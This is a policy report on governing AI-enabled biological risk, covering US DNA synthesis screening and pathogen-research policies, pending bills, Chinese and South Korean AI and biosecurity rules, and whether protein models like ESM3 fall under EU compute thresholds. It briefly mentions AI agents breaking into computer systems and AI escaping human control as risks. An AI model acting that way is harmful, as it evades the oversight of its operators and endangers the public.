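The last two steps are keeping a record and making a report. A refusal protects only the company that made it, since the customer can try elsewhere. A report lets the authorities connect suspicious orders placed with different companies. Records help investigators later, for example to find out who received a particular sequence. The June 2026 open letter signed by AI executives asked the government to make both screening and record-keeping mandatory (GEN, *Open Letter*, 2026).

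### What the United States had before

In 2023 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) gave suppliers updated, voluntary advice on these steps. Its *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023) set out baseline standards for the synthesis industry and best practices for everyone who sells, uses or transfers synthetic DNA. It also recommended that makers of benchtop synthesizers verify customers and identify sequences of concern before a machine makes them.

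In April 2024 the White House issued a framework that made screening a condition of federal life-science funding. The condition applies to purchases of DNA and benchtop synthesizers (ASPR, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*). The framework came out of an earlier executive order on AI, according to the forum post *White House publishes framework for Nucleic Acid Screening*.

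Under the framework, suppliers were asked to screen sequences and customers, report suspicious orders to the FBI, keep records and meet basic information security requirements. Its main weakness was that suppliers attested to their own compliance. They also chose their own screening software, so two companies could both claim to comply while flagging different orders.

In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework. The replacement came 15 months after the order's deadline, and until then the status of the old rules was confusing. According to ChinaTalk, the administration scrapped the framework. But Ram (2026) wrote in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* on 2 October that suppliers still had to prepare for a stricter standard due on 13 October.

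Under the planned change to that standard, suppliers would have had to catch sequences based on what they do rather than what they resemble. The government had promised guidance on how to apply the standard, but Ram reported that none had appeared. The White House issued its new policy about three weeks after the date passed.

### The November 2026 screening policy

The National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (NSTM-6) replaced the 2024 framework on 5 November 2026. Once fully in force, it will also replace the relevant parts of the HHS guidance, according to *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a summary by CITI Program, a company that trains researchers in compliance.

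The central requirement is that institutions and researchers receiving federal life-science funding, directly or through another recipient, buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers only from "Adherent Suppliers". HHS, working with the Department of Agriculture, will keep a public list of these suppliers, so laboratory managers will be able to look up a company instead of judging its screening themselves.

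To get on the list, a supplier must:

- send orders of 50 nucleotides or more (the units of DNA and RNA) to a verified screener
- verify its customers
- report flagged orders to the federal authorities
- keep screening records and records of its dealings with customers for at least eight years

A screener is the organisation or system that checks the sequence. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, will write the screening standards and verify that screeners meet them. It will also maintain the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for identifying them. NIST will therefore largely determine how far screening moves from checking what a sequence resembles to checking what it does.

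NIST will run adversarial tests on screeners and suppliers, according to NTI, so a company can no longer qualify just by declaring that it complies. This is the biggest change from 2024. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford University, called the change real progress in a Science article cited by the Chinese news report *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026).

Common standards also carry a risk, because if every screener uses the same list and algorithm, an error in either could affect the whole system. A mix of methods might catch some of what one method misses. NIST's tests make a shared error more likely to be found, provided the testers look for threats that are not already on the list.

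The new policy also changes who reports suspicious orders. The 2024 framework relied on suppliers, but screeners will now report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI, and suppliers will report any concerns they cannot resolve. This will make it harder for a supplier to withhold a report to keep a customer. But many flagged orders will come from legitimate scientists, so investigators could receive many false alarms.

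The rule for benchtop synthesizers is stricter than the one it replaces. The 2024 framework covered the sale of these machines, but once a laboratory had one, the supplier could no longer see what the laboratory made with it. NSTM-6 requires the machine to block any job that a verified screener has not authorised. NIST can set conditions for limited offline use.

That requirement applies only to new machines. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, pointed out that laboratories already own many older ones. The policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy old machines back, but does not require them to. The share of machines covered will therefore grow only as laboratories replace their equipment.

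The penalties apply to recipients of federal money and resemble those in the July research policy: loss of funding, up to five years of ineligibility and possible liability under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, so universities have a strong reason to control purchasing centrally.

It is less clear whether a listed supplier must also screen orders from private customers. NTI says that a supplier must screen "every order" of 50 nucleotides or more to qualify, but also that nothing requires suppliers with both federally funded and private customers to screen everyone. Most likely, the duty covers every order from federally funded buyers but not from private customers. Under the policy, agencies should encourage screening of all orders when they implement it, but it provides no way to enforce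 this.

The requirements will take effect in stages over 340 days, the last in October 2027. The timetable depends on NIST, because no supplier can use a verified screener until NIST has written the standards and tested a screener against them. NIST's duties are subject to available funding, and Endy doubted that enough money would arrive for so much work in so little time. If NIST falls behind, the government will have to delay the purchasing rule or leave laboratories with few suppliers to choose from.

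Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, welcomed the policy because it would make misuse harder, but he found some key terms vague, questioned the minimum length for screening and expected a lot of extra work for biosafety officers. He hoped that suppliers would respond by screening all their customers.

NSTM-6 is also easier to undo than a law. It calls for a review at least every four years, and a future president could change it without asking Congress. That flexibility helps technical standards keep up with new design methods, but it is less useful to a supplier deciding whether to invest in a screening system that the next administration may no longer require.

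### The July 2026 policy on pathogen research

In addition to the screening policy, which controls what a laboratory can buy, the *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* controls which experiments the government will fund. The research policy replaced a 2024 policy on dual-use research and enhanced pathogens, along with several older policies, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*.

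Under the earlier approach, which relied mainly on lists, reviewers first asked whether a project used a particular pathogen. The new policy focuses on what the research could produce, whichever biological agent it uses. HHS describes this as an approach based on the potential consequences of research, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*.

A project must meet two conditions to count as dangerous gain-of-function research. First, it must seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of an outcome listed in the policy, such as making an agent more harmful, more transmissible, or harder to detect or treat. Second, the result must be capable of causing significant harm to society. An experiment that changes an agent in one of the listed ways can therefore still be eligible for funding if serious harm is not a realistic possibility.

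An outcome test can cover unlisted agents, including new ones that an AI model helped to design. It can also avoid restricting harmless work merely because it involves a listed pathogen. But an outcome test is less predictable than a list, which a researcher can check in a minute. Researchers may have to argue about whether the risk of a particular outcome is "substantial", and two universities could reach different answers about the same experiment.

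The 2026 US research policy moves away from lists, while the screening policy of the same year requires NIST to maintain one. This difference makes sense because a committee can spend weeks on a research proposal, but a supplier needs a quick and consistent answer for each order, and software can provide that only if someone has defined what it should look for.

Review begins at the institution, which must have a review body and a responsible official, and must train its researchers every year. It must assess all its proposed and continuing life-science research, including projects that nobody suspects of being dangerous. Jay Bhattacharya, director of the National Institutes of Health, defended this broad scope in an article quoted by Nextgov, saying that the whole biomedical research enterprise must assess and monitor risks.

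If a project might meet the definition, the institution analyses its risks and benefits and plans how to reduce the risks. The independent body that serves all federal agencies then reviews the case. The project can receive funding if this process shows that it falls outside the ban. Because the process takes place before the award, researchers can still easily change or drop the experiment.

Agencies had up to 120 days from the policy's date of 20 July, or until mid-November, to explain how they would apply it. If they interpret the definition narrowly, risky work would remain eligible for funding, but a broad interpretation could discourage research on vaccines and treatments.

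### Does the research policy cover work done only on a computer?

The funding ban does not cover purely computational research unless it involves a country, institution or person of concern. The ban can apply once a scientist proposes to make or change an agent in a laboratory.

Suppose a university team wants to use a model to study a virus and then test some of the model's predictions. The computational stage can go ahead, although the university may still have to confirm that it is purely computational. The laboratory stage needs a full assessment before it starts. If the team orders DNA for the tests, the screening policy also applies to the purchase.

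One reason to draw the line there is that a ban on computational work that could in theory lead to a dangerous agent might also cover a large part of modern biology. The administration wants more research of this kind, and in November 2025 it launched the Genesis Mission, a programme using AI to speed up scientific discovery.

The ban does not apply to a team that publishes a dangerous design or releases a model that can produce one, because the team has made no physical agent. Someone else could then make the agent without federal money. Protection would depend on whether the DNA supplier screens the order and whether any other law covers the laboratory.

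The White House group that monitors AI in biology could warn early of such problems. If it found that computational work was creating serious risks, the government would have to change the funding rules or find another law that applied to people who publish designs and models.

### Laws that would bind suppliers directly

Congress could close the gap for private buyers by regulating sellers. The leading Senate proposal is S. 3741, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced in January 2026 with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Its screening duty would cover all providers that sell to US customers, and audits and adversarial tests would check their work, according to *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner.

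The bill would also require an assessment of existing federal powers over biosecurity, followed by a plan to fill gaps and simplify oversight. According to Mondaq, it would set up a "sandbox" at NIST for testing biosecurity tools, so that policy can adapt more quickly as the technology changes.

A House bill, H.R. 10197, followed on 31 August. Its official purpose is "to improve the security of nucleic acid synthesis in interstate and foreign commerce", and it went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)*. The reference to commerce suggests that its duties would not depend on research grants. It may be the bipartisan House bill from August Pfluger and Chrissy Houlahan that ChinaTalk describes as narrower than the Senate's.

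Neither bill had become law by 12 November, and both will expire if the current Congress ends in early January 2027 without passing them. NTI wants their sponsors to agree on a single bill for the next Congress. Under its proposal, the law would cover every provider, reseller and manufacturer of benchtop synthesizers, and the Commerce Department would have to write binding rules within a year. NIST would test screeners on AI-designed sequences as well as known ones.

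The Washington Examiner article lists other proposals with some of the same aims. One would direct NIST to develop technical standards for accurate and secure screening. Another, the Securing Gene Synthesis Act, would make screening mandatory and require federal agencies to buy only from verified providers. The number of bills shows wide interest, but it also means Congress has more versions to reconcile.

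Hopkins attributes the political support for screening to bipartisan concern about national security, backing from industry and recent biosecurity incidents. She also warns of regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to suit themselves. The risk is real because the large suppliers that support a mandate already have screening systems, and complicated rules could burden their smaller competitors. The larger industry of independent screeners she suggests could help, since small suppliers could buy screening instead of building their own systems.

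California's AB 1864 would regulate screening at state level, but whether it has become law is unconfirmed. A state rule could affect suppliers nationwide if it applied to every supplier with customers in California, because the state's biotechnology companies are too large a market for most suppliers to give up.

The United Kingdom issued screening guidance in October 2024 for companies that supply synthetic DNA and for their customers. The guidance is voluntary, so a British supplier that ignored it would not break any screening law. It still gives responsible companies a common standard, and customers can ask whether a supplier follows it.

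The European Commission's proposed Biotech Act would be binding. As an EU regulation, it would apply directly in every member state, regardless of who funded the customer. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must approve it before it takes effect, and it appears to have still been going through that process in late 2026.

Hopkins also counts New Zealand among the jurisdictions developing their own initiatives. It is unclear whether any New Zealand supplier or importer yet has a legal duty to screen.

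| Measure | Binding? | Whom it covers | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US NSTM-6 | Yes, as a condition of funding | Recipients of federal life-science money, and suppliers that want to sell to them | Issued; in full force from October 2027 |
| US S. 3741 | Would be | Gene synthesis providers that sell to US customers | Not passed |
| US H.R. 10197 | Probably would be | Synthesis in interstate and foreign commerce; exact scope unclear | Not passed |
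| California AB 1864 | Would be, if enacted | DNA suppliers; exact scope unclear | Outcome unconfirmed |
| UK screening guidance | No | Suppliers and users of synthetic DNA | In use |
| Proposed European Biotech Act | Would be | Suppliers in the EU market | Apparently still a proposal |
| New Zealand's plans | Unclear | Unclear | No binding duty confirmed |

### One sequence ordered by three buyers

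Suppose a US synthesis company receives three orders for the same sequence of concern, each longer than 50 nucleotides. The customers are a federally funded university, a US company with only private investors, and a laboratory abroad that has no US funding. All three say they are developing a vaccine. The DNA would be equally dangerous in the wrong hands, but the legal position differs between the orders.

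| Buyer | NSTM-6, once in full force | Other US law on the sale | If Congress passed S. 3741 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federally funded university | Binds the purchase | Rules on listed pathogens, if the material falls under them | Supplier must screen |
| Privately funded US company | Does not apply | Rules on listed pathogens, if the material falls under them | Supplier must screen |
| Laboratory abroad | Does not apply | Export controls, depending on the material and destination | Unclear for exports |

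The university has the clearest duties. From October 2027 it may place the order only with a supplier on the HHS list, and the supplier must send the sequence to a verified screener. The screener will flag the sequence and report it to the authorities, and the supplier will check the university and the scientist who wants the material. If the explanation is satisfactory, the supplier can still ship the order. As of December 2026, most of this has not yet taken effect, and during the transition the older HHS guidance recommends but does not require similar checks.

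The duty applies to the recipient of federal funding, so a university probably cannot avoid it by paying for the order with a private donation. If a researcher bought from a cheaper supplier that was not on the list, the whole university could lose money.

The private company has no duty under NSTM-6 to choose a listed supplier. The synthesis company may screen the order anyway, because it screens everyone or follows the voluntary guidance. If it does not, no general federal screening rule stops the sale. The Federal Select Agent Program may still apply, because its controls on listed pathogens and toxins also cover some of their genetic material, regardless of funding. However, some sequences that would concern a screener fall outside that programme.

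If the company joined the university's project and received part of the federal grant, it would become a subrecipient and the purchasing rule would cover it too. A start-up could therefore be covered at some times and not others as its funding changes, even while using the same laboratory and ordering the same DNA.

The main question for the laboratory abroad is whether its supplier needs an export licence. The Commerce Control List names goods whose export the US government restricts, including some genetic material from dangerous pathogens. The 2024 screening framework used this list to help identify sequences of concern in international orders. Export controls apply to the seller however the buyer is funded, but they cover only certain materials and destinations.

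S. 3741 might not require this supplier to screen orders from other countries. A law covering companies that sell to US customers would apply to the supplier, but the final wording would determine whether the screening duty extended to exports. NTI's proposed combined bill would remove the doubt by covering sales to both US and foreign customers.

The foreign laboratory could also buy from a supplier outside the United States, and US rules would usually not apply to the sale. A British supplier would have voluntary guidance to follow, and an EU supplier would have no duty under the Biotech Act until the proposal became law. ChinaTalk estimates that about 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers are in China, so Chinese rules affect many of the alternative suppliers. A foreign supplier that wanted American universities as customers would have to qualify under NSTM-6, but it would not necessarily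 have to screen the foreign laboratory's order in the same way.

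## China and South Korea: AI rules combined with biosecurity law

China and South Korea regulate both AI companies and biological laboratories, but neither country aims its binding AI rules at biological weapons. China's controls on laboratories are much more specific about biological risk than its controls on models.

### China's Biosecurity Law

China's Biosecurity Law took effect in April 2021, and the country's legislature amended it in April 2024, according to NPC Observer's *Biosecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*. The official English translation, which China Daily (2020) published under the same title, predates the amendment and may be out of date in some details.

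China's biosecurity law sorts biotechnology research into high-, medium- and low-risk activities according to the harm they could do to public health, industry, agriculture and the environment. Only an organisation legally established in China may carry out high- or medium-risk research. It must get approval or register the work, assess the risks, and prepare plans to prevent and respond to accidents. These duties apply to organisations whatever their source of funding, including companies with only private investors. The US research policy of July 2026 only encourages such companies to adopt similar oversight.

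Buyers and importers must also register equipment and "special biological factors" that appear on official lists, and the law bars private individuals from buying or holding listed items. These controls are cruder than the customer checks DNA suppliers make, but easier to apply. They cover a benchtop synthesizer only if officials have listed it. The law's articles on biotechnology do not require DNA suppliers to screen orders, and it is unclear whether other Chinese rules do.

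A laboratory that handles pathogens needs approval or registration, and individuals may not set one up or do pathogen experiments on their own. Official lists determine which experiments need a high-level laboratory. Work on highly pathogenic microbes also needs approval from a provincial or national authority. The police help supervise security at high-level laboratories, and the director must approve everyone who enters, which helps guard against insider threats.

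The penalties vary widely. According to China Daily's text, an organisation that does prohibited research faces a fine of 1 million to 10 million yuan, or 10 to 20 times its illegal gains if these reach 1 million yuan. The people in charge can lose the right to work in the field for ten years or for life. For a first violation of the safety rules for permitted research, an organisation that corrects the problem faces a fine of at most 200,000 yuan. It is unclear how often the authorities impose these penalties.

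Two of the law's articles on weapons could affect AI developers. The first prohibits anyone from helping others to acquire biological weapons "in any way". A developer who knowingly helped a weapons project would break that rule, but one who released a model that a stranger later misused probably would not. The second requires government departments to list organisms, toxins, equipment and technology that terrorists could use. Officials might be able to list a biological AI model as a controlled technology, although the article does not mention software.

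### China's binding rules on AI

China's main binding duties on AI apply to companies that offer generative AI services to the public in mainland China. These companies may have to complete security assessments and filings before launch, the technology analyst Poe Zhao writes in *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's* (The Indian Express). Regulators can also inspect the companies' training data and algorithms, so they could look for hazardous biological material. But the main purpose of China's binding AI rules has been to control politically sensitive content, according to Sheehan and Singer (2025) in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*.

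In April 2026 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other agencies added measures on ethical review. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* includes an unofficial translation. The measures cover AI research and development in China that may pose ethical risks, including risks to life and health. Universities, companies and other organisations doing such work must set up an ethics committee, but those without a suitable one can send projects to an outside service centre.

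Before a project starts, its leader must describe the algorithms, data sources, expected uses and ethical risks, and provide an emergency plan. The committee normally has 30 days to approve the project, ask for changes or reject it. It considers, among other things, whether the benefits justify the risks and whether users can control the system. It usually reviews approved projects at least once a year and can suspend them.

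A biological AI model could need this review because it may affect life and health. But the measures do not mention pathogens or weapons, and the committee usually belongs to the organisation that wants to build the model. A committee with no biosecurity specialist might well miss the danger.

Government-appointed experts conduct a second review of three kinds of project: systems that closely integrate people and machines, systems that can influence public opinion, and highly autonomous systems that make decisions where health or safety is at risk. An AI system that runs a laboratory with little human input might fall into the last group. A model that designs proteins probably would not qualify. A chatbot could qualify because of its influence on public opinion, but that reason is unrelated to biology.

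Implementation is still at an early stage. In May the ministry began a pilot programme in provinces with AI pilot zones, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026). Xinhua cites algorithmic discrimination and emotional dependence on AI as examples of the risks that prompted it.

China also has a national standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, which sets out detailed safety practices for generative AI services. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre in Washington that translated the standard, considers it unclear how far the authorities can enforce the stricter parts. The table separates binding rules from standards and guidance.

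| Chinese instrument | Legal force | Relevance to biological misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity Law | Binding | Controls research, listed equipment and pathogen laboratories |
| Rules on generative AI services | Binding on providers of public services | Allow inspection of training data, but mainly target content |
| AI ethics measures | Binding, on a trial basis | Cover risks to life and health without naming weapons |
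| Standard for generative AI services | Standard; partly unclear how enforceable | Sets general safety practices |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | Guidance | Names biological weapons and recommends excluding hazardous training data |

### Biological weapons in the safety framework

The clearest Chinese policy on biological misuse of AI is in a non-binding document, the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0. The standards committee TC260, which works under China's internet regulator, released it on 15 September 2025, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*.

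The framework warns that AI could weaken control over knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Training data may include basic knowledge of this kind, and many systems can also retrieve outside documents to answer questions. Extremists could combine these sources. China Daily reports that the warning also covers designing, making and using weapons.

One proposed remedy is to exclude sensitive data on such weapons from training. This would reduce what a model learns about them, but the model could still retrieve the same material later, which is one of the dangers in the framework's warning.

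The framework's treatment of open-weight models has a similar weakness. It recognises that criminals could use them to train malicious models, which Sheehan and Singer consider a significant step for a government that has generally supported open release. But its only remedy, which they call unsatisfying, is to strengthen assessment of how security flaws spread from one model to others. This deals with accidental defects but does little about users who deliberately change a model.

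Guidance can become binding faster in China than in the United States. TC260 published a draft plan for technical standards four months after the first version of the framework, and some standards on labelling AI-generated content have since come into force. Version 2.0 also calls for sector regulators to adapt its five risk levels to their own fields. A health or science ministry could base binding rules for biological models on these levels, but no such rules are publicly known.

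TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) followed on 14 September 2026, according to PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). Its preface stresses automated cyberattacks, dangers that spread from computers into the physical world, and AI that improves itself. Zhao points out that the framework asks developers to check safety during training but gives no outside evaluator an enforceable right of access.

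### What Chinese developers publish

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 companies with published policies on severe risks, none of them from mainland China. Outsiders therefore have no comparable statement of when a leading Chinese company would consider a model too great a biological risk, or how it would respond.

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, has published biological evaluations, so the list does not show that Chinese developers never test for biological risk. Companies may also test privately or give results to regulators. It is not publicly known whether regulators ask about help with pathogens when a company files a new service.

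Open-weight models make this gap more important. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a September 2026 Reuters report published in The Standard, describes how Chinese developers have increasingly promoted such models. A company that uses one to build a public chatbot in China takes on the duties of a service provider, but a developer that only publishes the weights may not. Chinese regulators also have little control over foreign users who download the weights.

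### Biology in the US–China dialogue

After President Trump met President Xi in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold talks on advanced AI and open a channel for reporting AI incidents. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said future talks could cover the spread of biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Neither government announced a commitment on biology.

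The incident channel may not help much with biological risk. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that a likely reason for a warning would be an AI agent breaking into computer systems. He added that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents, and then have to agree on when to notify each other. The time needed to trace an outbreak to an AI model would also delay a warning, a problem that also affects the EU's deadlines for incident reports.

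Triolo thinks the talks could define red lines on several subjects, including biosecurity, but Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* considers this more than the next phase can deliver. In *Establishing US-China cooperation on open-source AI-biosecurity risks*, Goldsmith argues that neither government benefits if terrorists can adapt open-weight models. He wants the two governments to share intelligence and develop common standards for laboratories that make biological material. These measures might be easier to agree on because they would not require either government to limit its own AI companies. The next round of talks was due in November, but it is unclear whether it produced anything on biology.

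### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act and its implementing decree took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. Jie (2026) reports in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* that the Act covers "high-impact" uses of AI, transparency for generative AI, and the safety of high-performance models.

South Korea's safety duties apply to AI systems trained with at least 10²⁶ operations in total, the same threshold as California's and ten times the EU's. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) explains that companies responsible for such systems may have to plan how to manage risks and protect users throughout a system's life, and report to the government. The Act appears not to name biological misuse. A general duty to manage risk could include it, but a company may have more freedom to overlook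 biology than under the EU's Code, which requires signatories always to assess CBRN risks.

The high-impact category adds little protection against biological risk because it depends on where people use AI. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고* lists health care, nuclear power, hiring and transport among the category's ten fields. A medical chatbot might qualify, but the purpose is to protect the patients who depend on it, not to stop someone from misusing a general-purpose model at home.

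South Korea has barely begun to enforce its AI law. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000 (Park, 2026), and the government has suspended fines for at least a year. *South Korea becomes second after EU to fully implement comprehensive AI law* (Yoo, 2026) reports that the suspension also covers fact-finding investigations. There will therefore be little evidence before 2027 of whether companies comply.

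In its release on the *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence*, the Ministry of Science and ICT says it will use the suspension to help companies prepare. A critic in IAPP's *South Korea's AI act designed to be all roar, no bite* argues that the government has neutralised the law by delaying its consequences and narrowing its reach. A period of adjustment is reasonable for small companies new to the paperwork, but harder to justify for the few developers able to train a model with 10²⁶ operations. Even after the suspension ends, a $20,000 fine would hardly matter to those developers.

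South Korea regulates high-risk pathogens separately through its infectious-disease law, and the suspension of AI fines does not affect those controls. It is unclear whether Korean DNA suppliers have any legal duty to screen orders.

### When two sets of rules close a gap

Combining two sets of rules helps most when each covers the people who escape the other. Suppose a rule on models and a rule on laboratories each cover 60% of attempts to cause harm and remove 90% of the risk from those attempts. Either rule alone would remove 54% of the total risk. Together they would remove only 59% if the same 40% of attempts escaped both, but 92% if each rule covered every attempt that escaped the other.

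On paper, China's combination of AI rules and biosecurity law covers people inside the country fairly well. A person who downloads an open-weight model and runs it privately avoids the rules on public AI services, but still cannot legally set up a pathogen laboratory or buy listed equipment. The Biosecurity Law fills this gap in the AI rules as long as the authorities enforce it and the person needs something it controls.

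China's AI rules and biosecurity law do much less to restrain users abroad, because they cover only Chinese services and Chinese laboratories. Only the laws of the user's own country would apply, and they may be weak. Other countries are therefore exposed to models that Chinese companies release, even if China's own laboratories are well controlled.

South Korea has a different gap. The AI Basic Act's safety duties do not apply to a model trained with less than 10²⁶ operations, whatever its capabilities in biology. Pathogen controls still apply if a user in South Korea tries to obtain or work with a listed organism. But if the user orders synthetic DNA that the pathogen controls do not cover, and the supplier has no duty to screen the order, neither set of rules would stop it.

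The two regimes also share little information. China's ethics measures require government departments to share registration data, but they do not require a committee that finds a biological danger to alert the officials who supervise laboratories. Such an alert could help inspectors decide which laboratories or purchases to check.

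## Biological AI models as a hard case

The EU, California, New York and South Korea all use thresholds of training computation to decide which AI models need the closest attention. This works fairly well for language models, whose abilities tend to grow with training computation, but badly for biological AI models. Most biological models also fall outside the legal definitions that accompany the thresholds.

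### Small, academic and open

A leading biological model can cost very little to train. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (Moulange, Langenkamp and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of RoseTTAFold, a popular open model that predicts the shapes of proteins. It has 130 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training), and its four-week training run on eight chips would have cost about $10,000. GPT-4, the most capable language model at the time, reportedly had about 1.8 trillion parameters and cost about $63 million to train. A rule that applies only to very large training runs would therefore cover GPT-4 but not RoseTTAFold.

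Low costs also allow university groups and start-ups in many countries to develop biological models, whereas the best language models come from a few companies that a regulator can easily identify. Moulange and colleagues warn that regulators would struggle to keep track of so many developers, and that differences between national rules would matter more. Small groups also lack the money and staff for the cybersecurity that a regulator might expect of a large company.

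Biological models are also harder to test, as Halstead pointed out in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (2024). Testers who question a chatbot mostly look for knowledge that experts already have, while those testing a biological model may need to find out whether it can produce a dangerous design that nobody has seen before. The only way to be sure the design works may be to make it. The adversarial testing that the EU requires for the most capable general-purpose models could therefore itself create a hazard.

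The last difficulty is that a protein model outputs a string of amino acids or a set of coordinates, while the criteria in the EU's guidelines include whether a model generates language, and those in California's SB 53 include whether its output is general. ESM3, the protein model that Qureshi and colleagues examined, shows how much depends on such definitions.

### Is ESM3 a general-purpose model?

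The company EvolutionaryScale released ESM3 in 2024 in three sizes, with 1.4 billion, 7 billion and 98 billion parameters. In *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model*, Hayes, Rao and colleagues (2024) describe training ESM3 to fill in hidden parts of data on the sequences, structures and functions of proteins. A user can supply part of a protein, or keywords for what it should do, and ESM3 proposes the rest. One of its designs was a working fluorescent protein that shares only 58% of its sequence with the nearest known one. Anyone can download a version of the smallest model for non-commercial use, but the two larger ones are available only through the company's servers, which filter requests.

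The EU AI Act's duties on severe risk apply to ESM3 only if it counts as a general-purpose model. Under Article 3(63), such a model must display "significant generality", perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently and fit into a variety of other systems. Qureshi and colleagues find that ESM3 easily meets the last condition, since other software can use its predictions. Whether it meets the first two is unclear because the Act does not specify whether generality within one field is enough. Proposing a sequence and predicting a structure are different tasks to a biologist, but a lawyer might see both as work on proteins.

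The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, offer support both for and against treating biological models as general-purpose. Recital 98 treats models as general if they have at least a billion parameters and were trained on large amounts of data using self-supervision at scale. Even the smallest ESM3 model meets the size threshold. But the examples in Recital 99 are models that handle text, audio, images or video.

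The Commission's guidelines lean towards excluding biological models. Their usual criterion is that a model was trained with more than 10²³ operations and can generate language, or images or video from text. The guidelines focus on language because it is used to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and they place models of physical systems out of scope. ESM3 accepts keywords about a protein's function, but it cannot write a sentence.

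Hopkins (2025), in *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law*, suggests two ways around this. First, the Commission could announce that protein and DNA sequences count as language, since the guidelines never specify *human* language. This reading is ingenious, but it fits poorly with the guidelines' stated reasons for choosing language. Second, the Commission could use the guidelines' exception for models that miss the usual criterion but still display significant generality. This is the better legal argument, although it depends on the phrase "significant generality", which the Act doesn't define. The guidelines are not binding in any case, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

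If ESM3 did count as general-purpose, the Commission would probably have to designate it before it qualified as a model with systemic risk, because its largest version used just over a tenth of the 10²⁵ operations at which the Act presumes such risk. The designation criteria in Annex XIII mention biological sequences as a type of input and output, which Qureshi and colleagues take as a sign that legislators had biological risk in mind. The wording could equally refer to a language model that has learned to read sequences, so it is weak evidence that legislators meant to cover pure protein models. Annex XIII also applies only to models that already count as general-purpose.

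The Act also has a category of "high-risk" systems, but Halstead thought biological models were unlikely to fall into it. The category depends on a system's intended use, and developers do not intend their models for weapons.

### An error in the case for the open version

Qureshi and colleagues focus on the open version of ESM3 because it is the easiest for a malicious user to copy. They report that its training took 1.07 × 10²⁴ operations, ten times the guidelines' level for general-purpose models, so only the language criterion would keep it from counting as one. But Hayes and colleagues give that figure for ESM3 "at its largest scale", with 98 billion parameters, and the developer's announcement, Biohub's *ESM3*, does the same.

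A standard approximation supports this reading:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a small unit of training data, such as one amino acid. The dataset contains 771 billion of them, so a 1.4-billion-parameter model that went through it once would need:

6 × (1.4 × 10⁹) × (771 × 10⁹) ≈ 6.5 × 10²¹ operations

That is about one-fifteenth of the guidelines' level. The estimate is rough because it assumes one pass through the full dataset of 771 billion tokens, and a small model may have been trained on only part of it. Still, the open model would have passed 10²³ operations only if it had been trained on the full dataset more than 15 times. For the largest model, the same formula and the published compute figure give about 1.8 trillion tokens, or a little over two passes, which is plausible.

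The correction weakens the argument for covering the open version of ESM3, which fails both parts of the Commission's usual criterion. Qureshi and colleagues propose removing the language requirement as one remedy, but this would bring in the largest ESM3 model and leave out the open one, which worries them most. EvolutionaryScale can already control the largest model. The correction doesn't affect the argument from Recital 98, which depends on parameters rather than operations, or the exception for unusually general models. Both would require the Commission to make a deliberate decision about a small model.

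The open ESM3 is also less worrying than its availability suggests. According to EvolutionaryScale's *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*, the company removed data related to viruses from the training set and filtered potentially harmful keywords.

Other open models pass the computation test. EvolutionaryScale announced a later family of protein models, ESM C, in *ESM Cambrian*, with open weights and a licence that permits commercial use. The largest took 2.37 × 10²³ operations to train, according to a model card reproduced in AlphaNeural's *ESMC 6B*. The language criterion therefore keeps this model outside the usual definition. ESM C mainly describes proteins in a form that other software can use, so it may have a weaker claim to generality than ESM3.

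### The US threshold of 2023

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI singled out biological models. It required developers to report to the federal government on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but set the threshold a thousand times lower, at 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The EU's guidelines also use 10²³, but there it helps define general-purpose models.

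The order only required developers to disclose their plans and how they managed risk, including any efforts to find dangerous capabilities and prevent theft. It did not require them to reduce the risk or delay a release. In August 2024 Halstead knew of only three public models above the threshold, including ESM3, and thought the duty might apply to just one.

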